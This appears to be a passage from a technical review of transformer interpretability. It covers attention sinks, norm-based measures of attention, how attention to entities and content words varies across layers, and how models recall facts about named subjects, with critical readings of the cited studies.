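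A nearly constant vector gives a nearly constant key. In many heads, training has placed the queries close to that key, so the first token gets a fairly high score from almost any position. It therefore gets much of the attention by default, unless another token matches the query better. For example, suppose the first token scores 5 and the other 99 tokens in the prompt score 0. The first token then gets a weight of 0.60. If one of the others is a name that scores 8, the name gets 0.92 and the first token drops to 0.05.

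The large state makes a sink easier to form, but models can form one without it. Sun and colleagues trained a series of Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, and one change to the normalisation reduced the largest entry from 3,818 to 92 but the share of heads with a sink only from 46% to 42%. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, retrained GPT-2 Medium to work without normalisation. The length of the first token's vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3 in the original model, but stays between about 300 and 500 in the retrained one. The share of heads giving the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. In the Qwen3 model that Yang and Song studied, the state grew abruptly at layer 6 for all 50 prompts, after 10 sinks had already formed at layer 3.

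### The circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 builds its sink from different parts. It adds a learned vector for each position, here called a position code, to the vector of the token. It also adds a fixed vector, the query bias $b_Q$, to every query in a head. The matching score between positions $i$ and $j$ therefore contains a term that doesn't depend on $i$ at all:

$$\Delta_j = b_Q \cdot (x_j W_K)$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$ and $W_K$ the matrix that turns it into a key. If this term is large for the first position, every later position will tend to attend there. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that the first layer's feed-forward network turns the first position code into a vector with three extremely large entries. In most heads from layer 4 on, the key matrix maps that vector close to the direction of the query bias, which makes $\Delta_1$ large.

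They tested this account by changing one part at a time and measuring the average weight on the first token again.

| Change to GPT-2 | Weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Remove the query bias | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the second position code | 0.017 |
| Swap the processed position signals of tokens 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position codes at the same place | 0.557 |
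| Set the first token's own vector to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip all feed-forward networks | 0.283 |
| Remove all position codes | 0.099 |
| Zero the three relevant columns of the key matrices | 0.367 |
| Zero three random columns | 0.563 |

The first word's position signal accounts for almost all of the attention sink, and the word's identity makes no difference. The query bias matters less, since removing it leaves nearly half of the sink in place. Ran-Milo and colleagues accept that other parts of the model must also contribute.

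The circuit can't be universal, because many models with strong sinks have no query bias. Other researchers have also found sinks in models without feed-forward networks or without positional encodings. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that training produces a sink using whatever components the architecture has.

### What triggers a sink

Even if the parts vary, many models may share the same trigger. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, looked for it in five models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Pythia families, all of which use RoPE, a method that marks position by rotating queries and keys. When they gave the first token's key the rotation of a random later position, the sink hardly weakened in any of the models.

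They then forced the 16th token of each text to attend only to itself, as the first token always does. The share of heads with a sink at that position rose from 0.7% to 84% in Llama 2 7B and from 0% to 51% in Qwen2-7B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral 7B.

When a token attends only to itself, its value vector passes through unmixed. To test whether the self-attention or the lack of mixing triggers the very large state, Kiya and colleagues used texts that repeat one token. Each position then spreads its attention over many tokens, but their value vectors are all the same, so the average equals any one of them. In Llama 3.2 3B, every position in such a text developed the large state. When they inserted a different token, positions before it kept the large state and positions after it did not. So the lack of mixing seems to be the trigger, at least in three of the five models. In Mistral 7B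 and Pythia 1B, the result was weaker and depended on which tokens they used.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) supports the idea that the sink comes from the rule against attending to later tokens. Its small attention networks were trained without position codes, on data in which no position was special, and still formed a sink on the first token. When the attention rule gave a group of opening tokens special status, the sink spread over the whole group.

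The start marker has an effect separate from that of the first position. When Kiya and colleagues moved it to the 16th position in Llama 2 7B, 76% of heads had a sink there and 92% still had one at the first position. A researcher who excludes only the first token from a layer profile may therefore miss a second sink later in the sequence.

### A large weight on a short vector

A sink can take most of a head's attention and still add little to the head's output if its value vector is short. For example, a first token with a weight of 0.80 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.08. A name with a weight of 0.10 and a value vector of length 3 adds one of length 0.30.

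Barbero and colleagues show a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that works much like this. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the start marker otherwise. Of the tokens in their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker the shortest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere.

A stronger test gives each head something it can attend to but copy nothing from. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) gave each head an extra learned key whose value vector was fixed at zero. The sink moved from the first token to the extra key, and the models performed about as well as before. When the extra value vector was instead fixed at a greater length, the sink moved back to the first token. Changes to the architecture that let a head output nothing also reduce attention to the first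 token. In the experiment by Qiu and colleagues, a gate that can scale down each head's output reduced this attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Rizwan and colleagues could not reproduce this in models with about a million parameters, which may be too small.

Not every sink is close to a null operation. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, measured value vectors in two diffusion language models, which fill in many masked words at once and whose sinks move from place to place. The average length of the value vectors was 2.36 at sinks and 7.60 at normal tokens in LLaDA, and 3.15 and 7.79 in Dream. With the LLaDA figures, a weight of 0.80 on the sink would contribute a vector of length 1.89, while a weight of 0.10 on a normal token would contribute one of length 0.76. The sink's value vector would not be short enough to cancel its larger weight, so researchers have to measure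 both.

Even a large contribution from the first token carries no information about the rest of the prompt, because in a model that reads left to right, the first token receives nothing from later tokens. Whatever a head copies from it is the same in every prompt that opens with that token, so it works like a constant built into the model.

### Measuring length instead of weight

In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the length of the weighted and transformed vector, $\lVert a_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, in response to an earlier version of this puzzle. BERT gives very large weights to punctuation and to the markers that open a text and separate its parts. Clark and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a head attends to a separator when it has no information to collect. Changing the weights on separators hardly affected BERT's predictions, which was consistent with that idea, but nobody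 had shown how a large weight could have so little effect.

Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and plotted, by layer, the attention weights and the lengths of the tokens' contributions. The markers and punctuation had high weights, but their contributions were generally small because larger weights tended to go with shorter transformed vectors. Across heads and positions, the correlation between the weight and the length of the transformed vector was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the opening marker and −0.25 for commas and periods. For all other tokens it was −0.06, so the two were almost unrelated.

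BERT also discounts common words by giving them shorter transformed vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words from most to least frequent and found a correlation of 0.75 between rank and vector length, compared with 0.06 between rank and attention weight. Attention weights alone would therefore miss most of the difference between how BERT treats "the" and a rare name. In a German-to-English translation model, lengths also matched source words to their translations better than weights did.

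A year later, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the measure to the whole attention step, including the residual stream and the normalisation. They split the result at each position into the part that came from other tokens and the part that came from the token itself, and computed

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \text{from other tokens} \rVert}{\lVert \text{from other tokens} \rVert + \lVert \text{from token } i \rVert}$$

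The table gives the average of this ratio over all tokens and layers for BERT and for RoBERTa, a later model of the same design.

| What the measure includes | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and transformed vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| The same, plus the residual stream | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Judged by attention weights alone, almost everything at a position comes from elsewhere in the text, but when the residual stream is included, less than a quarter does. This helps to explain why BERT's performance changed little when other researchers replaced many of its attention patterns with uniform weights.

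Individual values in BERT vary widely around the average, from 1.3% to 61.3%. Masked words, which BERT has to guess, take in relatively more from their surroundings in the middle and later layers. The last position of a prompt also has to produce a word that isn't there yet, so BERT's low average may understate how much information attention moves to that position.

### What length leaves out

Some studies measure the length of the value vector before the output matrix is applied. That matrix can stretch some directions and suppress others, so a long value vector may become a short one. Kobayashi and colleagues' measure avoids this problem by including the output matrix.

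Measuring the length of each contribution still ignores its direction. Two contributions of length 0.30 add up to a vector of length 0.60 if they point in the same direction, and cancel out if they point in opposite directions.

Direct logit attribution accounts for direction, but it has to treat the final normalisation as a fixed scaling, although every contribution affects that scaling. Baroni and colleagues compared its estimates for the attention heads of GPT-2 Small with the true direct effects, which they obtained by subtracting each head's output and recomputing the scores. The average error was 49% of the average effect. In their version of the model without normalisation, the error was zero.

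None of these measures covers what later layers do with a contribution, such as copying it to another position or cancelling it.

### What the sink does for the model

A token can matter to a model even if heads copy nothing from it. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks keep a deep model from mixing its tokens too much. Every layer of attention averages over positions, and after many layers the vectors would become too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to the sink leaves the vectors almost unchanged.

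To test this, they changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the change spread to the vectors at other positions. It spread much further when they left out the start marker, and the attention patterns became smoother. Their theory also implies that models trained on longer texts should have more sinks. In models with about 120 million parameters, sinks were almost absent after training on texts of 128 tokens and common after training on much longer ones, although all the models predicted text about equally well.

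The largest effect appeared in a small model whose training texts all began with the start marker. When the marker was removed, the share of heads with a sink fell from 91% to 0.05%, and the prediction loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, which means the typical probability of the correct next token fell by a factor of about 130. Some of this damage may have come from giving the model a kind of input it had not been trained on. A model trained without a fixed marker used whatever token came first as its sink and reached the same loss of 2.69.

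Attention knockout increases all the remaining weights, and this side effect can be severe when the knockout targets the first token. Removing a sink that holds 0.80 of a head's attention makes the other weights five times as large, so any damage may come from extra mixing rather than from the loss of information at the first token.

Models can do without sinks if they have another way to switch heads off. Sun and colleagues trained models with gates that depend on the current input, and the sinks nearly disappeared with little effect on prediction. This suggests that models need some way to limit mixing, and that sinks are one way to do it. Other sinks may carry more information. *BOS Summary* (2026), which is about models that process images as well as text, cites an analysis in which the sink encodes global information that shapes the output.

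### Punctuation as a store of information

Periods and line breaks can also become sinks. According to Sun and colleagues, these tokens attend mostly to themselves in the early layers and then develop the same large state as the first token. But unlike the first token, a period comes after a sentence, so it can receive information about that sentence and pass it on.

In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models* (2026), Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues tested whether it does. They trained GPT-2 Small, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Gemma-2 2B to answer simple logic questions with "true", "false" or "unknown". A typical prompt states that Harry is tall and that tall people are round, then asks whether Harry is round. After training, the models were right at least 93% of the time.

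Chauhan and colleagues tested whether punctuation was necessary by setting the vectors at all periods and at the question mark to zero in one layer. They tested whether it was sufficient by keeping those vectors and setting all the others to zero. In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of the twelve layers. In DeepSeek, this was true only of the first layer. In Gemma, punctuation was sufficient in three layers but was not both necessary and sufficient in any layer.

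The GPT-2 result is less striking than it looks because much of it comes from the question mark. Counting layers from 0, the question mark alone was sufficient in layer 4 and in the last five layers. The question mark is also the final token in the example prompts. If the model's answer is read from the final token, as is usual for this kind of classifier, the vector there has to contain the answer by the last layers, whatever the token is. The periods are better evidence. They were necessary in layers 0 to 4, though not sufficient there.

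Zeroing vectors also has side effects. When the periods' vectors were zeroed in layer 4, GPT-2 did well if the question mark was one of the few vectors left, but did worse as more of the other tokens were kept. Extra information should not hurt, so Chauhan and colleagues suspect that the other tokens dilute the question mark. Whatever the cause, testing whether a token is sufficient by removing nearly all the others also removes their competition for attention.

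They got more specific evidence by patching. They replaced the vector at the period after "Dave is nice" with the one from the period after "Ben is purple", then asked whether Ben is purple. In DeepSeek, the answer matched the new sentence in just over 20% of cases for most layers, but in about 60% at layer 4. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, while Gemma's answers hardly changed. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, patching the sentence's words but not its period worked well in the earliest layers and much less well from around the layer where patching the period had the most effect. We would expect this if the content of the sentence moves to the period in the first few layers.

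In these two models, then, attention to a period in a middle layer may carry the content of the preceding sentence, including any name in it. A profile that counts only attention to the name's own tokens would miss this. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that small models with short context windows compress information in this way more than other models do, but a comparison of three models that differ in many respects isn't enough to establish that. Their interventions changed the vectors at the punctuation marks and let the attention weights change as a result, so they show where information was stored but not which heads collected it.

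## The rise and fall of attention to content words and entities across layers

In some published profiles, attention to names and other content words roughly follows an inverse U, low in the early layers, highest in the middle and low again in the late ones. This is the shape we would expect if, as is commonly thought, early layers process the surface of the text, middle layers its meaning and late layers the choice of the next word. Other profiles keep rising to the last layers or have several peaks. The shape also depends on how researchers treat the attention sink.

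### Concept words in Llama 2

The clearest rise and fall comes from *LayerCake*, which measured attention in Llama 2 7B on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. It sorted the tokens of each question into three groups: punctuation, including the marker that opens every text; function words, such as "what", "is" and "the"; and concept words, which include most other words, such as nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers. For each of the model's 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, it plotted the average share of attention that the answer's first token gives to each group.

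Punctuation gets the most attention in layers 0 to 4, and function words get little at any depth. The share of attention on concept words rises from layer 5 to layer 16, falls from 17 to 27 and rises again from 28 to 31, so the curve fits an inverse U only through layer 27. LayerCake interprets the first rise as the processing of meaning, the fall as consolidation and the second rise as a final return to the key words. These interpretations are guesses based on the shape of the curve.

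Concept words are also a much broader class than entities. In "What is the most popular sport in Japan?", the concept words are "most", "popular", "sport" and "Japan", and only "Japan" is a name. Attention to "Japan" could peak at a different layer without much effect on the total attention to all four words.

It is also unclear which prediction the curve describes. The paper takes the weights from the first answer token, "Baseball" in this example. If that means the position of "Baseball" itself, the model uses these weights to predict the token after "Baseball", when its answer is already settled.

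### Suppressing attention stage by stage

LayerCake also tested which attention the model needs. It divided the layers into the same four stages, used attention knockout on one group of tokens in one stage at a time, and measured accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text.

The damage from cutting concept words doesn't follow the rise and fall of attention to them. If the profile showed where the model depends on these words, cutting them should do little damage in layers 0 to 4 and much more in the middle, but early cuts did the most damage. The number of layers can't explain the early damage, because the early stage has only five layers and the next one has twelve. Cutting punctuation hurt more than cutting concept words, and cutting function words made little difference.

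Parts of the result agree with the attention weights. Function words get little attention and matter little, and punctuation gets the most attention in the stage where cuts reduce accuracy most. But the punctuation group includes the start marker, which is the sink, and removing a sink scales up all the other weights. The researchers suspect that losing the marker caused much of the drop in accuracy. The comparison is also imperfect because the attention profile comes from short factual questions and the accuracy figures from a different task.

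In one example, the researchers cut attention to punctuation in early layers and to concept words in middle layers in the same run. The answer to the question about Japan changed from "Baseball" to "Sumo". They present this as evidence that these tokens matter at these layers. But sumo is a Japanese sport, so the model evidently still had information from "sport" and "Japan". That information could have come through the layers they didn't change or through other positions.

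Another experiment seems to support the profile. LayerCake's main aim is to make answers more accurate by comparing a normal run with a run in which some attention is suppressed. It computes the probability of each next token $x$ as

$$p(x) \propto \exp\big[(1+\alpha)\log p_{\text{normal}}(x) - \log p_{\text{suppressed}}(x)\big]$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the normal run counts. The formula favours tokens that become less likely when attention is suppressed. The table shows the percentage of TruthfulQA questions on which Llama 2 7B then ranked the correct answer first. Without the method, the model scored 34.18%.

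| Layers | Attention to concept words | Score when suppressing concept words | Score when suppressing punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Below punctuation | 31.01 | 36.20 |
| 5–16 | Rising | 37.72 | 32.25 |
| 17–27 | Falling | 29.49 | 24.18 |
| 28–31 | Rising again | 29.24 | 25.82 |

Suppressing concept words improved answers only in layers 5 to 16, where attention to them rises, and made answers worse in the last four layers, where attention to them rises again. The score depends on whether the disrupted run makes errors that are useful to subtract, so it doesn't directly measure how much the model depends on these words. A run that has lost too much information may not make such errors. The HellaSwag test is more direct evidence of what the model relies on, and its results don't match the attention profile.

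### Attention to names in other models

LayerCake's curve covers one model and one benchmark. Several studies have looked at names specifically, and they found different shapes.

The earliest study is by Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*. They ran the smallest GPT-2 on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia and computed how much of each head's attention goes to each part of speech. They excluded attention to the first token, which received 57% of all attention on average. The five heads that attend most to proper nouns are all in the last three of the model's 12 layers, while the five that attend most to determiners, such as "the", are all in the first four.

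This places attention to names mainly in the late layers. But the analysis ranks individual heads and pools attention from every position in the sentence, so the average over all heads at the last position could look different. Late attention to names can be useful. For example, one of the heads attends from a comma to the place name before it, as in "Marietta, Georgia", where the city helps to predict the state.

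*Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (2021) found an even stronger rise in BERT-large, which it trained to find names in a text and label them as, for example, people or places. It counted the heads whose highest attention weight falls on the name. Only a few of the 16 heads per layer did this at the bottom of the 24-layer model, but almost all did in the last two layers. Models for this task usually predict the label from the vectors at the name itself, so late attention to the name is unsurprising. The paper's training methods, which push the model to rely more on context, reduced the number of such heads in the top layers.

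The *Deneb-Vritra* profile, which tracks attention from marker tokens to their own names, has several peaks. They don't seem to be noise, because the profile had a rank correlation of 0.94 with that of the released version of the model and 0.96 with that of another variant. Attention to a marker's description peaks in a partly different set of layers, the last of which is layer 22.

A third part of the prompt, which the paper calls the state, received 3.0% of the attention in layer 0, 24.2% in layer 12 and 32.6% in layer 27. So in the same model on the same inputs, attention to one group of tokens peaks several times across the layers, while attention to another rises. State tokens make up 38.5% of the positions, so the attention they receive starts far below an even share and doesn't reach it.

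None of these three studies found a single middle-layer peak for names. They cover three kinds of model and three tasks, so their results could differ because of the model or the task. Together with LayerCake's result, they give little reason to expect an inverse U for entities in general.

Attention to one name in one model can have two profiles across layers, depending on the position it is measured from. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) measured attention to a person's name from the name's own last tokens, where the model can combine the parts of the name, and from the position where it predicts a fact about the person. The paper warns that these measurements are purely correlational and do not account for the value vectors.

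### Recency and entropy

Researchers sometimes divide a model into stages using other quantities that also change with depth. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured contribution to the prediction instead of attention. Their measure, conductance, adds up gradients through a layer as the input changes from a neutral baseline to the real text. They applied it to four models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B, using ten-word windows from eight texts.

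In all four models, the weight on recent words grew with depth. The last two of ten words had roughly 30 to 40% of the total weight in the early layers, compared with 20% under an even split. In the final layer, the last word alone had nearly 100%. Shuffling the words of a story barely changed how the weight was distributed across positions, with correlations above 0.99, so the trend doesn't depend on what the text means.

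Rahimi and colleagues also averaged over positions to compare types of words. Nouns, verbs and other content words contributed more than function words in the early layers, and the difference faded in later layers. By this measure, content words matter most in layers earlier than those where LayerCake found the most attention to them.

The model can retain information from earlier words even as it gives more weight to recent ones. It predicts from the vector at the last position, so information from other positions must reach that vector by the end of the last layer. Rahimi and colleagues suggest that recent positions have by then collected the necessary information from earlier words. Attention to a name may fall in late layers for the same reason.

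Entropy measures how widely a position spreads its attention. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Growing Transformer*, computed it at the last position of a prompt with $N$ tokens as

$$E = -\frac{1}{\log N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j \log a_j$$

where $a_j$ is the weight on token $j$. It is 0 when one token gets all the attention and 1 when every token gets the same. They averaged it over the heads of each layer in Qwen3 0.6B, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, on 11 tasks from arithmetic to questions about long documents.

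Attention entropy went through the same three phases in all three models and on all the tasks. It dropped sharply in the shallow layers, rose gradually and fell again in the middle layers, and rose once more in the deep layers before a final drop. The inverse U in the middle layers is not evidence that attention to names peaks there, because high entropy means that attention is spread over many tokens, and a head that focuses on one name has low entropy.

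Much of the entropy curve may reflect how much attention goes to the sink. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, one of which is the sink, and the other 99 share the remaining attention equally. With 0.10 of the attention on the sink, the entropy is 0.97. With 0.70 on it, the entropy falls to 0.43, even though attention is still spread evenly over the other 99 tokens. Consistent with this, Chen and colleagues found that most low-entropy heads in Qwen3 0.6B behave like sinks. Disabling the high-entropy heads reduced performance most, so spread-out attention isn't just noise.

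### How the sink changes the shape

Attention to the sink also varies across layers. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) counted how often a head attends to the first token more than to any other. In the paper's models with the usual softmax, this was rare in the first layers, most common in the middle and less common at the end. Attention to the sink therefore peaks in the same layers where many people expect attention to names to peak.

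The effect on a name's profile can be large. Suppose the last position places the following attention mass on a name and on the sink in three layers of a model.

| | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on the name | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Mass on the sink | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Name's share of the remaining attention | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

The last row removes the sink by dividing the name's mass by whatever the sink leaves over:

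$$\tilde{M}_{\text{name}} = \frac{M_{\text{name}}}{1 - M_{\text{sink}}}$$

In the middle layer, the corrected value is 0.09 divided by 0.30, or 0.30. The middle layer gives the name 1.5 times as much attention as the early layer before the correction, and 4.5 times as much after it. The peak in the middle layer therefore looks much taller, although the attention weights are the same.

A sink that weakens in the middle layers, as in the Llama 3.1 models, can also create a peak. Suppose a name always gets a tenth of the attention that the sink leaves over, and the sink takes 0.80 in an early layer, 0.40 in a middle layer and 0.80 in a late layer. The raw attention on the name is then 0.02, 0.06 and 0.02, so it triples in the middle layer even though the name's share of the non-sink attention stays at a tenth.

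This matters for the curve in LayerCake, which counts the start marker as punctuation. Function words get little attention at any layer, so most of any increase in the concept words' share of attention must come from the punctuation group. Concept words may have gained attention relative to other words, or the sink may just have weakened. A separate curve for the start marker would help distinguish these explanations.

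When a layer has many heads, the result of removing the sink depends on whether the heads are corrected before or after they are averaged. Suppose two heads each give the name a weight of 0.01, but one gives the sink 0.98 and the other gives it 0.02. Correcting each head first gives the name 0.50 and 0.01, for a mean of about 0.26. Averaging first gives 0.01 for the name and 0.50 for the sink, so the corrected value is only 0.02. The 0.26 comes almost entirely from the first head, which is nearly inactive.

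The corrected profile shows which tokens a head attends to most, apart from the sink. The raw profile is a closer measure of how much information the head moves, because it contains the weights that multiply the value vectors, but it leaves out the vectors' lengths.

### Attention between noun phrases in the last layer

Some researchers use attention to entities to measure how well a model tracks them through a text. Jeon and Strube (2025), in *Entity Tracking in Small Language Models*, proposed this as a diagnostic that takes little compute and tested it on five instruction-tuned models with up to about 4 billion parameters. They count any noun phrase of up to four words as an entity, including pronouns such as "it". They average the attention of all heads in the last layer and divide it into three parts, according to whether it connects two entity tokens, two other tokens or one of each.

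Their main analysis doesn't compare these shares with what evenly spread attention would give. On single-sentence film reviews, more than 70% of the attention involved at least one entity token, which they take as a sign that entities anchor the model's attention. But noun phrases make up much of an ordinary sentence. In the example they use to explain the method, 6 of the 11 tokens belong to noun phrases, so 45 of the 55 pairs, or 82%, include an entity token. A share above 70% could therefore arise without any preference for entities.

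The last layer is also an odd place to look for attention to entities, because that attention would be low there if it did follow an inverse U. In the final-layer measurements by Jun and colleagues, the reply the model was writing had a lift of 65 to 72 for well-known characters, while the character's profile, which contains most of the information about who is speaking, had a lift of only about 0.7. By this standard, the model would seem to attend little to the character it is playing.

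Jeon and Strube then fine-tuned the models to rate the film reviews on a five-point scale. They write that the share of attention between entity tokens increased in all the models while the share between other tokens decreased, and they credit the better ratings to this shift. Their figures show nearly the opposite. The table gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning, and the change in each share of attention in percentage points.

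| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Between entity tokens | Between entity and other tokens | Between other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.38 | 0.60 | −0.91 | +0.95 | +0.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.26 | 0.52 | −0.94 | +0.52 | +3.22 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.45 | 0.52 | −0.62 | −0.27 | +0.26 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.41 | 0.52 | −0.49 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 0.42 | 0.61 | +0.04 | −0.02 | −0.16 |

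In four of the five models, attention between entity tokens fell and attention between other tokens rose. In the fifth, Phi-3.5, attention between entity tokens rose by 0.04 points, which is too little to explain a 19-point gain in accuracy. The total attention involving entities doesn't support the claim either, since it fell in three models and rose by no more than 0.04 points in the other two.

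The three shares should add up to 100% by definition, so their changes should sum to zero. But the changes sum to +2.80 points in Llama 3.2 1B, and they don't sum to zero in any of the other models. The totals may have included attention outside the three groups, such as attention to the start marker.

In their limitations section, Jeon and Strube treat attention as a correlate of entity tracking, not its cause. But their fine-tuning results don't show that correlation, since accuracy rose in every model while attention between entities mostly fell. Rating film reviews is also a weak test of entity tracking, because a single adjective often conveys the judgement and the text is usually one sentence long.

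### What follows from a peak

If a profile peaks at layer 15, the measured position gives the chosen tokens a larger share of its attention there than at other layers. With the sink removed, the peak can also show that the model attends more to these tokens than to the other words. It can't show that the model first takes in information from the tokens at layer 15. In work by He and colleagues, copying a name could depend on early layers that did none of the copying. The fall after a peak doesn't show that the model has stopped using the tokens' information, because other positions may now hold it.

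Researchers can learn more by comparing the same layers under two conditions. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) compared known names, which Gemma 2 2B can recall facts about, with unknown ones. Two heads that help to retrieve facts, in layers 18 and 20, attended more to the known names. Adding a direction associated with unknown entities to the model's state at the last token of a name reduced attention to that name, even if it was known, and adding one associated with known entities increased it. The height of a peak can therefore depend on whether the name is known, so a profile averaged over famous and obscure people mixes the two cases.

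Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology. Some models were trained with eight relevant documents attached to each question, and others with none. They then tested all the models with documents that supported the right answer. In all four subjects, the models trained with documents gave the test documents more attention than the other models did, mostly in the middle layers. Because the test prompts were the same, the difference must come from the training.

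They also trained only the attention modules in some models and only the feed-forward networks in others. The models with trained attention did better when the documents were right but were more easily misled when the documents were wrong. This is good evidence that training attention makes a model rely more on its documents, but it doesn't show that the middle layers are responsible, because the training changed attention in every layer.

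## Recalling a fact about a named subject

To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a language model has to combine the name, the relation in the prompt and something it learned in training. Geva and colleagues traced the layers and positions where the model combines these. They found that the model does much of its processing of the name at the name's own position, before the last position reads it, so a layer profile measured from the last position misses that processing.

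The prompts came from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements. The researchers kept only the prompts that each model completed correctly, which left 1,209 for the 48-layer GPT-2 and 1,199 for the 28-layer GPT-J. Both models are now mostly of historical interest, but other researchers have since tested parts of the account on newer models.

### When the last position reads the name

Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to stop the last position from attending to the subject's tokens ("Beats Music"), nine layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. The probability of the answer fell most when they blocked middle-to-upper layers, by up to 60% in relative terms (from 0.50 to 0.20, for example). Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45%, and this drop came in earlier layers. The relation therefore reaches the last position before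 the information about the subject does.

Some of the damage comes from losing the attention sink. The subject of this prompt includes the first token, so blocking the subject also blocks the sink. When Geva and colleagues left the first token visible, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40% instead of 60%. The drop from blocking the relation in layers 5 to 20 of GPT-J shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The two peaks still came at different layers.

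Most of what the last position reads from the subject comes from the subject's last token. When Geva and colleagues hid all but one of the subject's tokens, GPT-2 usually kept its answer if the last one was visible. When they hid the last token, the probability of the answer typically fell by 50 to 100%. The last token is the only one in the name that can attend to all the others, so it is the natural place for the model to combine them.

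### How the model resolves a name

The last token of a name often means little by itself. In "Diana, Princess of Wales", it is "Wales". Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, showed how the vector at such a token comes to stand for the whole name. They wrote a second prompt that lists a few subjects with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder, "x". They then replaced the vector at "x" with the vector at "Wales" from a chosen layer, and let the model continue the text by describing whatever the vector represented. Vicuna 13B, a fine-tuned version of Llama, gave these descriptions:

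| Layer of the vector | Description | What it fits |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom | Wales |
| 3 | A country in Europe | Wales |
| 4 | A title held by female sovereigns or queens consort | A princess, but no particular one |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife | Any Princess of Wales |
| 6 | Diana, the first wife of Prince Charles | The person named |

The vector takes in the nearest words first and "Diana" last. This happens through attention from one part of the name to another.

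Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated the test with the 200 most popular and 200 least popular subjects in a question-answering dataset, and compared the model's descriptions with those on Wikipedia. The match improved over the first five layers and then slowly declined, and it was much worse for the least popular subjects. They suspect that the placeholder's original vector, which remains in the layers below the replacement, interferes with the description when the replacement comes late, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that the model loses information about the name.

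A correct description shows that the vector is enough for the model to identify Diana, but the vector may not have held her dates or her marriage, because the model can add those facts in the layers after the replacement.

### What the name's position comes to contain

Once the model has combined the tokens of a name, it adds facts about the subject to the vector at the name's last token. To detect these facts, Geva and colleagues took that vector in each layer and converted it into scores for candidate tokens, as the model normally does only after its final layer. They counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject.

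This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The average of the subject's initial token codes gave only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J. For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the top tokens in GPT-2 included "Jr", "Sr" and "era" in layer 25, and "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers" by layer 35. The method is less accurate in early layers, which may exaggerate the rise, but Geva and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole rise.

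Most of these associations come from the feed-forward networks. When Geva and colleagues set the output of ten consecutive early feed-forward networks to zero at the name's last token, the share of related tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 fell by about 88%. Removing the attention outputs instead lowered it by less than 30%. For Beats Music, one of the main contributions from the feed-forward network in layer 20 has "Apple", "iPod" and "iOS" among its top tokens.

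At this point the model gathers many associations with the name. It can't be looking up the owner in particular, because the words "is owned by" come after the name and the name's position cannot attend to them. A later step has to pick the right association.

### How attention extracts the answer

Geva and colleagues next examined what attention adds to the last position. They converted each layer's attention output into token scores and counted an extraction event when the top token was the model's eventual answer. Attention produced an extraction event in at least one layer for 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 and 76.7% in GPT-J, compared with 31.3% and 41% for the feed-forward networks.

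Extraction depends on both the subject and the relation. In GPT-2, the extraction rate fell from 68.2% to 30.2% when the last position couldn't attend to the subject, and to 31.5% when it couldn't attend to the other tokens. Extraction also depends on how earlier layers process the subject. When Geva and colleagues gave the later attention layers the subject's vectors from an early layer, the rate fell by up to 50%.

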